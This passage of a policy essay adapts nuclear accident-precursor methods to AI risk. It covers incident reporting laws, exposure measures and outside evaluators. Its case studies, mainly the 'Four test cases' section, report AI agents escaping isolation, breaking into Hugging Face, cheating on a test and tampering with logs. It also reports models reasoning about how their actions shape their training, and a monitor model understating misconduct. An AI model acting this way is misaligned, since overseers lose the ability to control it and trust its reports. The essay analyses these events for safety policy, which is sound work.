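One part of the argument is a prediction about observable events. Anthropic expects that a model inside the company would have to attempt harmful actions many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then probably prevent the harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, if monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt and a model makes ten attempts, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that all ten attempts happen outside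 monitoring, the chance of missing them all rises to about 22%.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic ran about 141,000 tests in which its models may have had unintended access to the internet. The models broke into real systems in three cases, and Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after events at OpenAI. The comparison is not exact, because these were evaluations and the prediction is about use inside the company. Still, the late discovery counts against the assumption that monitoring would catch at least one attempt.

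For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. Testers can investigate that, but the threshold does not predict how often any event will happen. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the report's main threat models. The omission also matters for testing risk estimates, because security breaches are among the more frequent and visible AI events. Abaluck's forecasting scheme would cover such breaches, but it does not specify a sequence of events linking them to a catastrophe.

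### When the estimate is "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models. Incidents therefore changed a risk estimate, which is one purpose of a precursor program, but no one outside the company can tell by how much. The estimate rose tenfold if "very low" means 1 in 100,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 10,000, but it only doubled if they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. No later count of incidents could show that either reading was wrong.

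The rating also combines the estimated risk with uncertainty about that estimate. Anthropic's individual claims implied a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. With numbers, it could have reported the two separately, for example as a central estimate of 10⁻⁵ with a range that now reached 10⁻³.

METR's review of this part of the report shows how little an outside assessor can do with such a rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report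 far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

That doubt matters more than the agreement. Suppose Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" 90% of the time if it really was low, and 80% of the time if it was ten times higher. A "low" rating would then raise the odds of the lower risk, relative to the higher one, by a factor of only about 1.1. The reviewers and the company could also agree on the word "low" while having different probabilities in mind.

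METR had more to work with when it reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's warning threshold there is progress twice as fast as before AI began to help. The company concluded, with less confidence, that it had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive non-public data and found it plausible that the company had already crossed it. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The pace of progress is hard to measure, but data might settle the disagreement over whether it has doubled.

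Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies across the industry also do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, so it is premature to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" safety. A developer could make a rating of "low" testable without publishing a probability of catastrophe, by predicting the rate of one early step and explaining how that step leads to the catastrophe.

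### Four test cases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, focusing on July 7 to July 13. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the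 test.

The break-in was an incident, since the agents attacked a real company. It was also a precursor under the sequence above, because the agents had escaped their isolation, gone days without being stopped, and gained access to computers outside OpenAI. But they had not set themselves up where nobody could reach them, and they rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people.

To score the event, an analyst would have to estimate how easily the remaining steps could have happened. One agent that had taken part in the attack vetoed a plan to gain further access by deceiving people. Under the nuclear rules, the analyst could not treat that veto as certain and would need to know how often such agents go ahead with a plan like this. Nobody has that figure. Hundreds of agents attacked, but they shared one message board and one flawed test, so this looks like one precursor rather than 700. The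 three meltdowns at Fukushima raise the same question of whether to count one event or several.

The next case is a result from an evaluation in which testers weaken a sandbox on purpose. Suppose a new model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3% of the scenarios, compared with 40% for an older model. Because the testers created the weakness, none of these incidents brings a catastrophe closer.

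The NRC counts some failed tests as precursors, but only when the equipment was already unavailable to the plant before the test. Here the safeguard was missing only during the test. The result is better used to estimate how often a model exploits a gap it finds, which is one probability in a sequence of events. If 1,000 real runs a year had similar gaps, the new model should exploit the gap in about 30 runs and the older one in about 400. The developer could compare these predictions with its logs if the test scenarios resemble real work and the models behave in tests as they do elsewhere.

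A model's reasoning is harder to classify when no harmful action follows. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might influence its later training, and sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. It appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organization Apollo Research, warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals and pursue them after release.

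That warning describes an accident sequence in which the reasoning is one step. The sequence also requires a model with bad goals, which they did not find, and training that fails to correct those goals. Apollo was testing the model rather than training it, so the reasoning did not protect any goal from a real correction, and the finding is best recorded as a hazard. If a developer found the same reasoning during training and showed that it had made the training less effective, that would be a degraded condition, because a safeguard would not have been working. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find such reasoning during training to disclose it.

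The last case is the chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient could die, and the developer should investigate, but the event is not a precursor unless someone can describe a path from it to a catastrophe. Similarly, the NRC does not score a worker's fall from a ladder at a nuclear plant for core damage, even when the injury is serious. If a precursor record included every harmful AI error, the count would mostly reflect how many people use chatbots rather than the risk of a catastrophe.

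### One event, two scores

Suppose that an agent gets out of its sandbox while working inside an AI company, and staff discover it within the hour. The three remaining safeguards are the ones in the sequence above. Two analysts estimate how likely each was to fail:

| Remaining safeguard | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alarm in time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Access controls keep the agent from outside computing power | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
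| Companies find the agent and shut it down | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Score | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻² | 500 |

Neither analyst's estimate for any single safeguard is unreasonable, but the differences multiply to a factor of 500. On the nuclear scale, this would be an ordinary precursor by the optimist's score and a significant one by the pessimist's. The gap is almost as wide as the one between the 1982 analysts and INPO over Rancho Seco, even though those analysts had a plant design and years of equipment records to work from.

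Both scores also assume that the safeguards fail independently. If there is even 1 chance in 1,000 that a single cause defeats all three, the optimist's score rises from 5×10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³. AI safeguards have an obvious common cause of failure, because developers use AI models to monitor other AI models. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model to read the Hugging Face transcripts, although that model had played a minor part in the break-in. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had done so on purpose, but a monitor that tends to understate the misconduct of the agents it watches is not a fully independent safeguard.

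Experiments could narrow part of the gap. If the company staged 20 escapes without warning its monitoring team, the optimist would expect the team to miss two and the pessimist would expect it to miss ten. If it missed nine or more, the optimist's figure of 0.1 would be very hard to defend, since the chance of that result would be about 1 in 17,000 if the figure were right. The final safeguard is much harder to test, because a company cannot safely release an agent onto the internet to find out whether anyone can shut it down.

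The absence of a catastrophe also limits how high the scores can be. If there were 40 such escapes a year, the pessimist would expect an average of one catastrophe a year. After three years and 120 escapes without one, the rule of three would put the average score below 3/120, or 2.5×10⁻², which is the pessimist's figure. The same record would be almost no help in judging whether the optimist's score was too low. Confirming a score of 5×10⁻⁵ in this way would take 60,000 escapes without a catastrophe.

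### What the record offers without agreed scores

Counts don't depend on the disputed probabilities. Both analysts agree that an agent escaped, and if they also agree on the exposure, they can compare the number of escapes with any rate that a developer predicted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such count in unusual detail. The company's first search found three break-ins, and it later discovered a fourth in test records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Automated filters flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude, Anthropic's own model, to examine more closely, and Claude found no other case of similar or worse severity.

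Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but the wider search included a great deal of activity with little opportunity for a break-in. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. There were three break-ins among them, a rate of one in 47,000, which is more than 2,500 times higher. The lower rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model does when it has the opportunity. All four break-ins also happened in tests from the same outside partner, which had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they may count as only one event when estimating how often developers make such mistakes.

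Analysts who disagree about scores may still agree on a ranking. Suppose another escape went further than the original because the monitoring also failed. The optimist would score it at 5×10⁻⁴ and the pessimist at 5×10⁻², but both would rank it above the original. Analysts will always agree on the ranking when two events lie on the same path and one got further along it, as long as each analyst uses the same probabilities for both events.

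Analysts can rank events differently when the events lie on different paths to catastrophe. For example, an event on the path to a biological attack might leave only one safeguard, which the optimist expects to fail 1 time in 1,000 and the pessimist 1 time in 100. The optimist would rank this event the most dangerous of the three, and the pessimist would rank it the least dangerous.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) offers a way to compare AI incidents without probabilities. It rates each incident on two scales, one for how deceptive the agent was and one for overreach, meaning how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. These scales are useful for comparing behavior, but they do not measure how close an event came to catastrophe. A cooperative agent with too much access may be closer to causing serious harm than an agent that lies and breaks every rule in a well-sealed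 sandbox, because only one safeguard may remain to stop it instead of several.

Searching for missing sequences requires no scores, and it may be the most valuable use of an AI precursor record today. Anthropic claims in its report that its threat modeling is sufficient, meaning that its eight pathways cover the important ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's threat model covers AI that does harm on purpose and excludes honest mistakes, but he argues that much of the harm at OpenAI, including damage to the training process, was a side effect of agents pursuing a good test result. If he is right, a model can corrupt safety research without intending to sabotage it, and the list needs another pathway.

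Others may reply that such damage fits an existing pathway if the pathway is described more broadly. Independent reviewers could still test the claim by taking all the serious incidents from the past year and counting how many fit none of the eight pathways as Anthropic defined them beforehand. The NRC did something similar when it counted the precursors missing from the plants' own risk assessments.

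### Proposals for an AI precursor program

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to the news site The Decoder. This is part of what an accident precursor program would need. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and these could go into such a log.

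The investigations would examine what "motives" led an agent to misbehave and how its training and deployment produced them. The answers could help developers prevent a repeat, but would not by themselves show how close an event came to catastrophe. Investigators would also have to identify which safeguards were left and estimate how likely each was to fail.

Neither METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, nor Abaluck's forecasting scheme explains in detail how to score an event. An AI version of the NRC's program would need a defined end state, published accident sequences, a threshold for counting an event and a measure of exposure. The NRC's contractors started with a few crude event trees and revised them for decades. AI developers could start similarly small, with the sandbox sequence and two or three others, and leave the scores blank until they have evidence about the safeguards.

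## What AI incident reports record and what they leave out

An AI precursor program would need a reliable supply of reports. Suppose a developer predicts ten sandbox escapes per million agent-hours, and a year later a public list shows eight escapes at that company. The list is a fair test of the prediction only if it meets four conditions:

- The reporting threshold stays fixed, so that the same kind of event counts every year.
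- The developer reports nearly every event above the threshold.
- Each report has enough technical detail for an analyst to place the event on an accident sequence and see which safeguards were left.
- Someone measures the exposure, which here is the number of agent-hours.

US nuclear plants come close to meeting all four. Sattison explains that the industry already had a legal duty to report when the precursor program began. Licensees follow very detailed guidelines to file event reports in a standard format, and NRC staff question anything unclear. The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at every plant to oversee daily activities, and they find events that the reports miss, such as the generator failure at Waterford. A licensee that hid an event would therefore have a good chance of being caught, and the penalties are severe. Exposure is easy to measure because the number of running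 reactors is known.

Even this system's threshold has changed. From 1984 the NRC required a detailed report of every unexpected reactor shutdown, which brought more events to the analysts' attention. Sattison recommends keeping reporting and screening rules consistent so that analysts can follow trends. He also warns that a precursor program has to deal with companies' reluctance to disclose proprietary information and their fear of repercussions, concerns that AI developers share.

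### Public databases

The best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, draw largely on press reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database and two similar projects as voluntary and crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the organizers filter and publish them.

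In practice, an event enters such a collection if a journalist or volunteer notices it. That depends on how interested the press is in AI that month and how visible the harm was. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is likely to be included, but an agent that spends an hour outside its sandbox and harms nobody will not be unless the developer discloses it. Anthropic did not know about its models' break-ins until it searched old test records, so no journalist could have reported them at the time.

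Wei and Heim call the databases good first steps, but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The databases also lack support from industry and government, and most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast this with a US directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programs, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Unlike an engineer who knows why a spillway failed, someone who reads about an AI incident in a newspaper usually cannot say which of the company's safeguards were working.

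The databases can still help find accident sequences missing from a risk estimate, because a single well-documented story can be enough to identify one. But the number of stories cannot be used to test a predicted rate, because nobody knows what share of events the press reports.

### California and New York

Laws that require developers to report incidents could produce a more complete record. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. Both apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

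The enacted California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the final New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a reportable event in the same way. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
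2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

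A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

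The first three kinds of incident all require actual harm, so a harmless near miss is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm when they narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

New York's bill became narrower too. An earlier version, published by the New York State Legislature, made some incidents reportable even if they caused no harm, as long as they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These incidents were unrequested autonomous behavior by a model, theft or escape of its weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use. This standard is close to the idea of a precursor in nuclear safety. According to *New York Finalizes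 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the governor negotiated the final version with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026, and some of its key definitions now match California's.

The table applies both definitions to four near misses in which nobody is hurt, assuming that each one materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

| Near miss | Reportable under the enacted laws? | Reportable under the earlier New York bill? |
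|---|---|---|
| Spies steal a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent leaves its sandbox through a gap, without deceiving anyone | No | Yes |
| An agent deceives its developer to disable monitoring during ordinary work | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon, and police intervene in time | No | Possibly |

The enacted laws therefore leave out most of the events that a precursor program would collect. The event in the last row is the most worrying omission, because every step under the developer's control failed and only the police prevented the attack.

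Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported. It apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would be reportable only as deception. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring, but the agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people. They were also in an evaluation, though it was designed to test hacking rather than deception. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, must report a safety system failure whether or not anyone was deceived or hurt.

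Companies have exploited weaknesses in disclosure rules before. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers facing unclear rules denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later issued a recall for the same defects. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, so companies did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The exemption for evaluations in the AI laws makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, but developers could stretch it to cover events that surprised the testers.

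### What the states will learn

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires them to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

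The penalties are modest. New York can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing its bill. Neither law places inspectors inside the companies, so a developer that fails to report an incident is probably much less likely to be caught than a nuclear plant operator.

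The required report gives only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. An analyst could not have scored Sequoyah's generator failure from so little information. If a developer reported only that an agent had disabled its monitoring, an analyst would not know whether access controls were still working or how long the agent had run unmonitored. Developers may file an amended report if they learn more, but neither law requires them to. New York's new oversight office can demand further information after an incident, according to Wiley, so it could get the missing details without new legislation.

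The public will learn even less, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws. They will instead publish yearly summaries of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, points out that California's summary will not identify the models involved. If the summary gives a total of four incidents, an outside analyst will be unable to score them or tell whether one company had all four.

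State officials will be better able to compare some of a developer's advance risk estimates with its incident reports, because the same office will receive both. Large developers must send that office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If the summaries describe the risk only as "low", though, the office will have the same difficulty METR had with Anthropic's report.

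### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* quotes the legal definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these results:

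- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A harmless near miss does not meet this definition. The Commission describes the duty as an early warning system, and it could work as one for dangers that cause small harms before large ones, such as a medical device that misreads one scan in a thousand. It would give no warning of a danger whose first harm is a catastrophe. It would also collect many events that could not lead to one. For example, a recruitment system that unlawfully rejects women is rightly a serious incident under the third item, but it is not a precursor to losing control of AI.

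The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced that the duty would apply from August 2026. An amending law came into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) shows that obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, which probably also delays the reports.

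Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice, and the reports it requires would be much more useful to a precursor analyst. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the commitments. Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective actions, which is most of what an analyst needs to place an event on a sequence. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and others a clear way to report them.

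Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amending law makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the office will receive serious incident reports. Collecting many of the reports in one office makes it easier to notice the same failure at two companies.

The Commission also wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider realizes what happened. These records would contain near misses, even if the provider never had to send them to anyone.

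### Near misses in other industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that mandatory reporting generally covers events that caused severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The AI laws also mostly require reports of severe harm, but the AI industry has not yet supported a comparable voluntary system for near misses.

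Incident reports that leave out near misses could omit most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio for AI were 300 to 1, a record limited to harmful events would omit more than 99% of all incidents. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and many near misses would have little connection to a catastrophe, but the record could still lose a large amount of information.

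The most admired voluntary reporting system is the one for US aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and, with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards that no other source had recorded.

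A similar NASA-run system for railroads did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some of them quit because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would behave more like the railroads. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Another voluntary aviation program relies on partnerships with labor unions, and AI companies have hardly any unions.

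Legal risk also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if opposing lawyers could not obtain them. Firms that fear lawsuits may even keep fewer records, and a risk charge that rose with each report would give them another reason to do so. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government may need separate systems for learning from events and for punishing companies.

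The suggestion is sensible for finding new hazards, but a voluntary system cannot supply the rates needed to test a risk estimate. If NASA receives twice as many reports about confusing runway signs, pilots may be confused twice as often or may be twice as willing to report it. The NRC's analysts can count precursors because licensees have to report failures that caused no harm. To do the same, an AI regulator would have to require reports of a few clearly defined near misses, such as any escape from a sandbox. It would also have to punish concealment severely and not penalize the near miss itself. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies should not be punished for near misses they report themselves.

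An organization other than the enforcing agency could hold the data. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists the output of one such program, which covers offshore energy, shipping and public transit. The bureau does not regulate any of those industries.

### Why a count needs an exposure figure

Even complete reporting would leave the question of how many events to expect. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

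reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events reported

Suppose reports of AI agents leaving their sandboxes rise from 20 to 120 in a year. The escape rate per agent-hour could have stayed the same, fallen or risen. If developers ran three times as many agent-hours and reported twice the share of escapes, the rate stayed the same. If they ran twelve times as many agent-hours and reported the same share, the rate fell by half. If neither agent-hours nor reporting changed, the rate rose sixfold.

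Crash rates can be calculated for driverless cars because the number of miles they drive is known. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) covers the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. The company had a clear interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of the calculation because Waymo and its critics measure miles the same way, and US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

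The mileage is less informative about rarer events. If comparable human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, they would average about 2.7 fatal crashes over 270 million miles and have none 7% of the time. Even if the cars had no fatal crashes over that distance, the record would not quite show, at the 95% level, that they have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

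An injury rate also leaves out near misses. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so these events add nothing to the count of injury crashes.

### The equivalent of a mile for AI agents

No single unit will suit every step toward an AI catastrophe. Nuclear analysts already use two kinds. They count losses of outside power per reactor-year, because these can happen at any time, and failures of a backup generator per attempt to start it. AI analysts could make similar choices:

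| Unit of exposure | What it could measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | How often escapes and similar events begin | Agents work at different speeds, and many hours offer no opportunity to escape |
| Tasks or transcripts | How often agents misbehave on similar work | One task may take a minute and another a week |
| Runs with a way out, such as live internet access | How often an agent takes an opportunity | Developers do not always know which runs had one |
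| Harmful actions that monitoring should catch | How often monitoring fails | Nobody sees the missed actions unless testers staged them |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate, as it did for Anthropic's break-ins. A developer that wanted to look safe would choose the larger one. The regulator should therefore set both the denominator's unit and the threshold before anyone counts the events.

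Total agent-hours can also overstate how much experience a record contains. If 1,200 agents run for a day, they accumulate 28,800 agent-hours. But those hours may amount to little more than one trial if the agents all share a single flawed test, as OpenAI's did. Waymo's cars share software too, but each meets different streets, drivers and weather. An analyst would want to know both the total agent-hours and how many distinct tasks and environments they covered.

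Developers hold most of these figures. They can count the tasks that agents perform on their own servers, and they alone know how many agents they run internally for research and testing. A cloud provider that rents them computers may know how much computing time the agents used but not what they did. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the figures are scattered among the users, and no one can calculate the total.

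California and New York do not require incident reports to include a measure of exposure, such as agent-hours. If California's summary shows six incidents in one year and 12 in the next, readers will not know whether AI became more dangerous or companies used more of it. Developers who worry that publishing their agent-hours would reveal too much to competitors could give the figures to the regulator in confidence, or publish only the change from a base year, which would be enough to show whether the incident rate had risen.

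### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two AI developers gave outside evaluators access somewhat like that of resident inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

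OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could see what no reporting law currently captures, such as near misses that the developer never noticed and the number of hours its agents ran. They could also estimate how complete the developer's own log is. Suppose the company has logged 30 sandbox escapes in a quarter. The evaluators search the transcripts independently and find 20, of which 12 are in the company's log. The log contained 60% of the escapes that the evaluators found. If it contained the same share of all escapes, there were about 50 in total. The true number is probably higher, because escapes that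 are hard for the company to detect are likely to be hard for the evaluators to detect too. Even so, a rough estimate would be better than assuming that the log is complete.

The evaluators have less power than the NRC's inspectors, who work for a regulator and can examine a plant without its owner's consent. METR and the others work at the companies by agreement. They cannot fine a developer for withholding a transcript, and no law in California or New York requires a developer that ends the arrangement to invite them back. An NRC inspector's finding can also become a precursor's official score, whereas no regulator has to act on an embedded evaluator's report.

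Redactions can also remove the evidence that outsiders need most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep technical methods private, but readers must take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Publishing the number of escapes and the agent-hours over which they occurred would reveal much less about how Anthropic builds its models. If a developer guaranteed evaluators the right to publish those figures, outsiders could compare the escape rate with the developer's predictions, even if the details of each event stayed confidential.

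## Whether past AI events predict the risk of later models

Suppose an evaluator inside an AI company counts every sandbox escape in a year and divides by the number of agent-hours. The resulting rate is a fair test of what the company predicted for that year's models. Using it to estimate the risk of next year's models also requires assuming that they resemble the models that produced the escapes.

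Nuclear analysts assume that conditions haven't changed whenever they apply a past failure rate to a later period. In their 1983 review, Basin and colleagues thought that the first precursor report's accident rate could have had predictive value only if everything that affected the risk had stayed the same. For AI, this assumption can fail because models improve, developers fix what went wrong, many events share one cause, and models may behave differently in tests.

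### Models change faster than reactors

A reactor can run for decades on largely the same design, but AI developers replace their best models within months. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow tenfold in a year.

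A safeguard may therefore have held only because the models were weak. Suppose that agents escaped their sandboxes 40 times last year but never got past the access controls. The controls may be good, or the agents may have lacked the skill to defeat them, and the record would look the same in both cases. In the second case, it can't be used to predict whether the controls would stop a model with ten times the time horizon. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk at Anthropic to be low mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that reason will no longer hold as the models improve.

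Some safeguards are already weakening, including the use of AI models to monitor other models' actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, warned in May 2026 that the conditions for this kind of oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An analyst who uses last year's incidents to estimate the chance that monitoring misses an escape will therefore probably get a figure that is too low for this year's models.

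An old record can also overstate the risk of later models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

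The pace of change is also in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If defeating a company's safeguards is more like messy real work than like a benchmark task, last year's events may stay relevant for longer than we would expect from the 3.6-month figure. But neither measure tracks the specific skills an agent would need to defeat safeguards.

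One response is to use only recent events, though this makes the sample smaller. The table assumes 40 escapes a year, none of which gets past the access controls. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that the controls fail.

| Length of record | Growth in time horizon over the record | Escapes | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 12 | 22% |
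| 1 year | 10 times | 40 | 7% |
| 2 years | 100 times | 80 | 4% |

After 3.6 months, the controls could be failing one time in five without the analyst having a strong reason to suspect it. Short records work well only for events that happen hundreds or thousands of times a year.

An analyst can recover some of the lost data by grouping events according to model capability instead of date. Different companies' models reach the same capability level at different times, so events at that level keep accumulating. Basin and colleagues suggested sorting events by reactor type or manufacturer for a similar reason. The 1982 report had divided the number of auxiliary feedwater system failures by the operating years of all US reactors, including the type that has no such system, which made the failures look rarer than they were.

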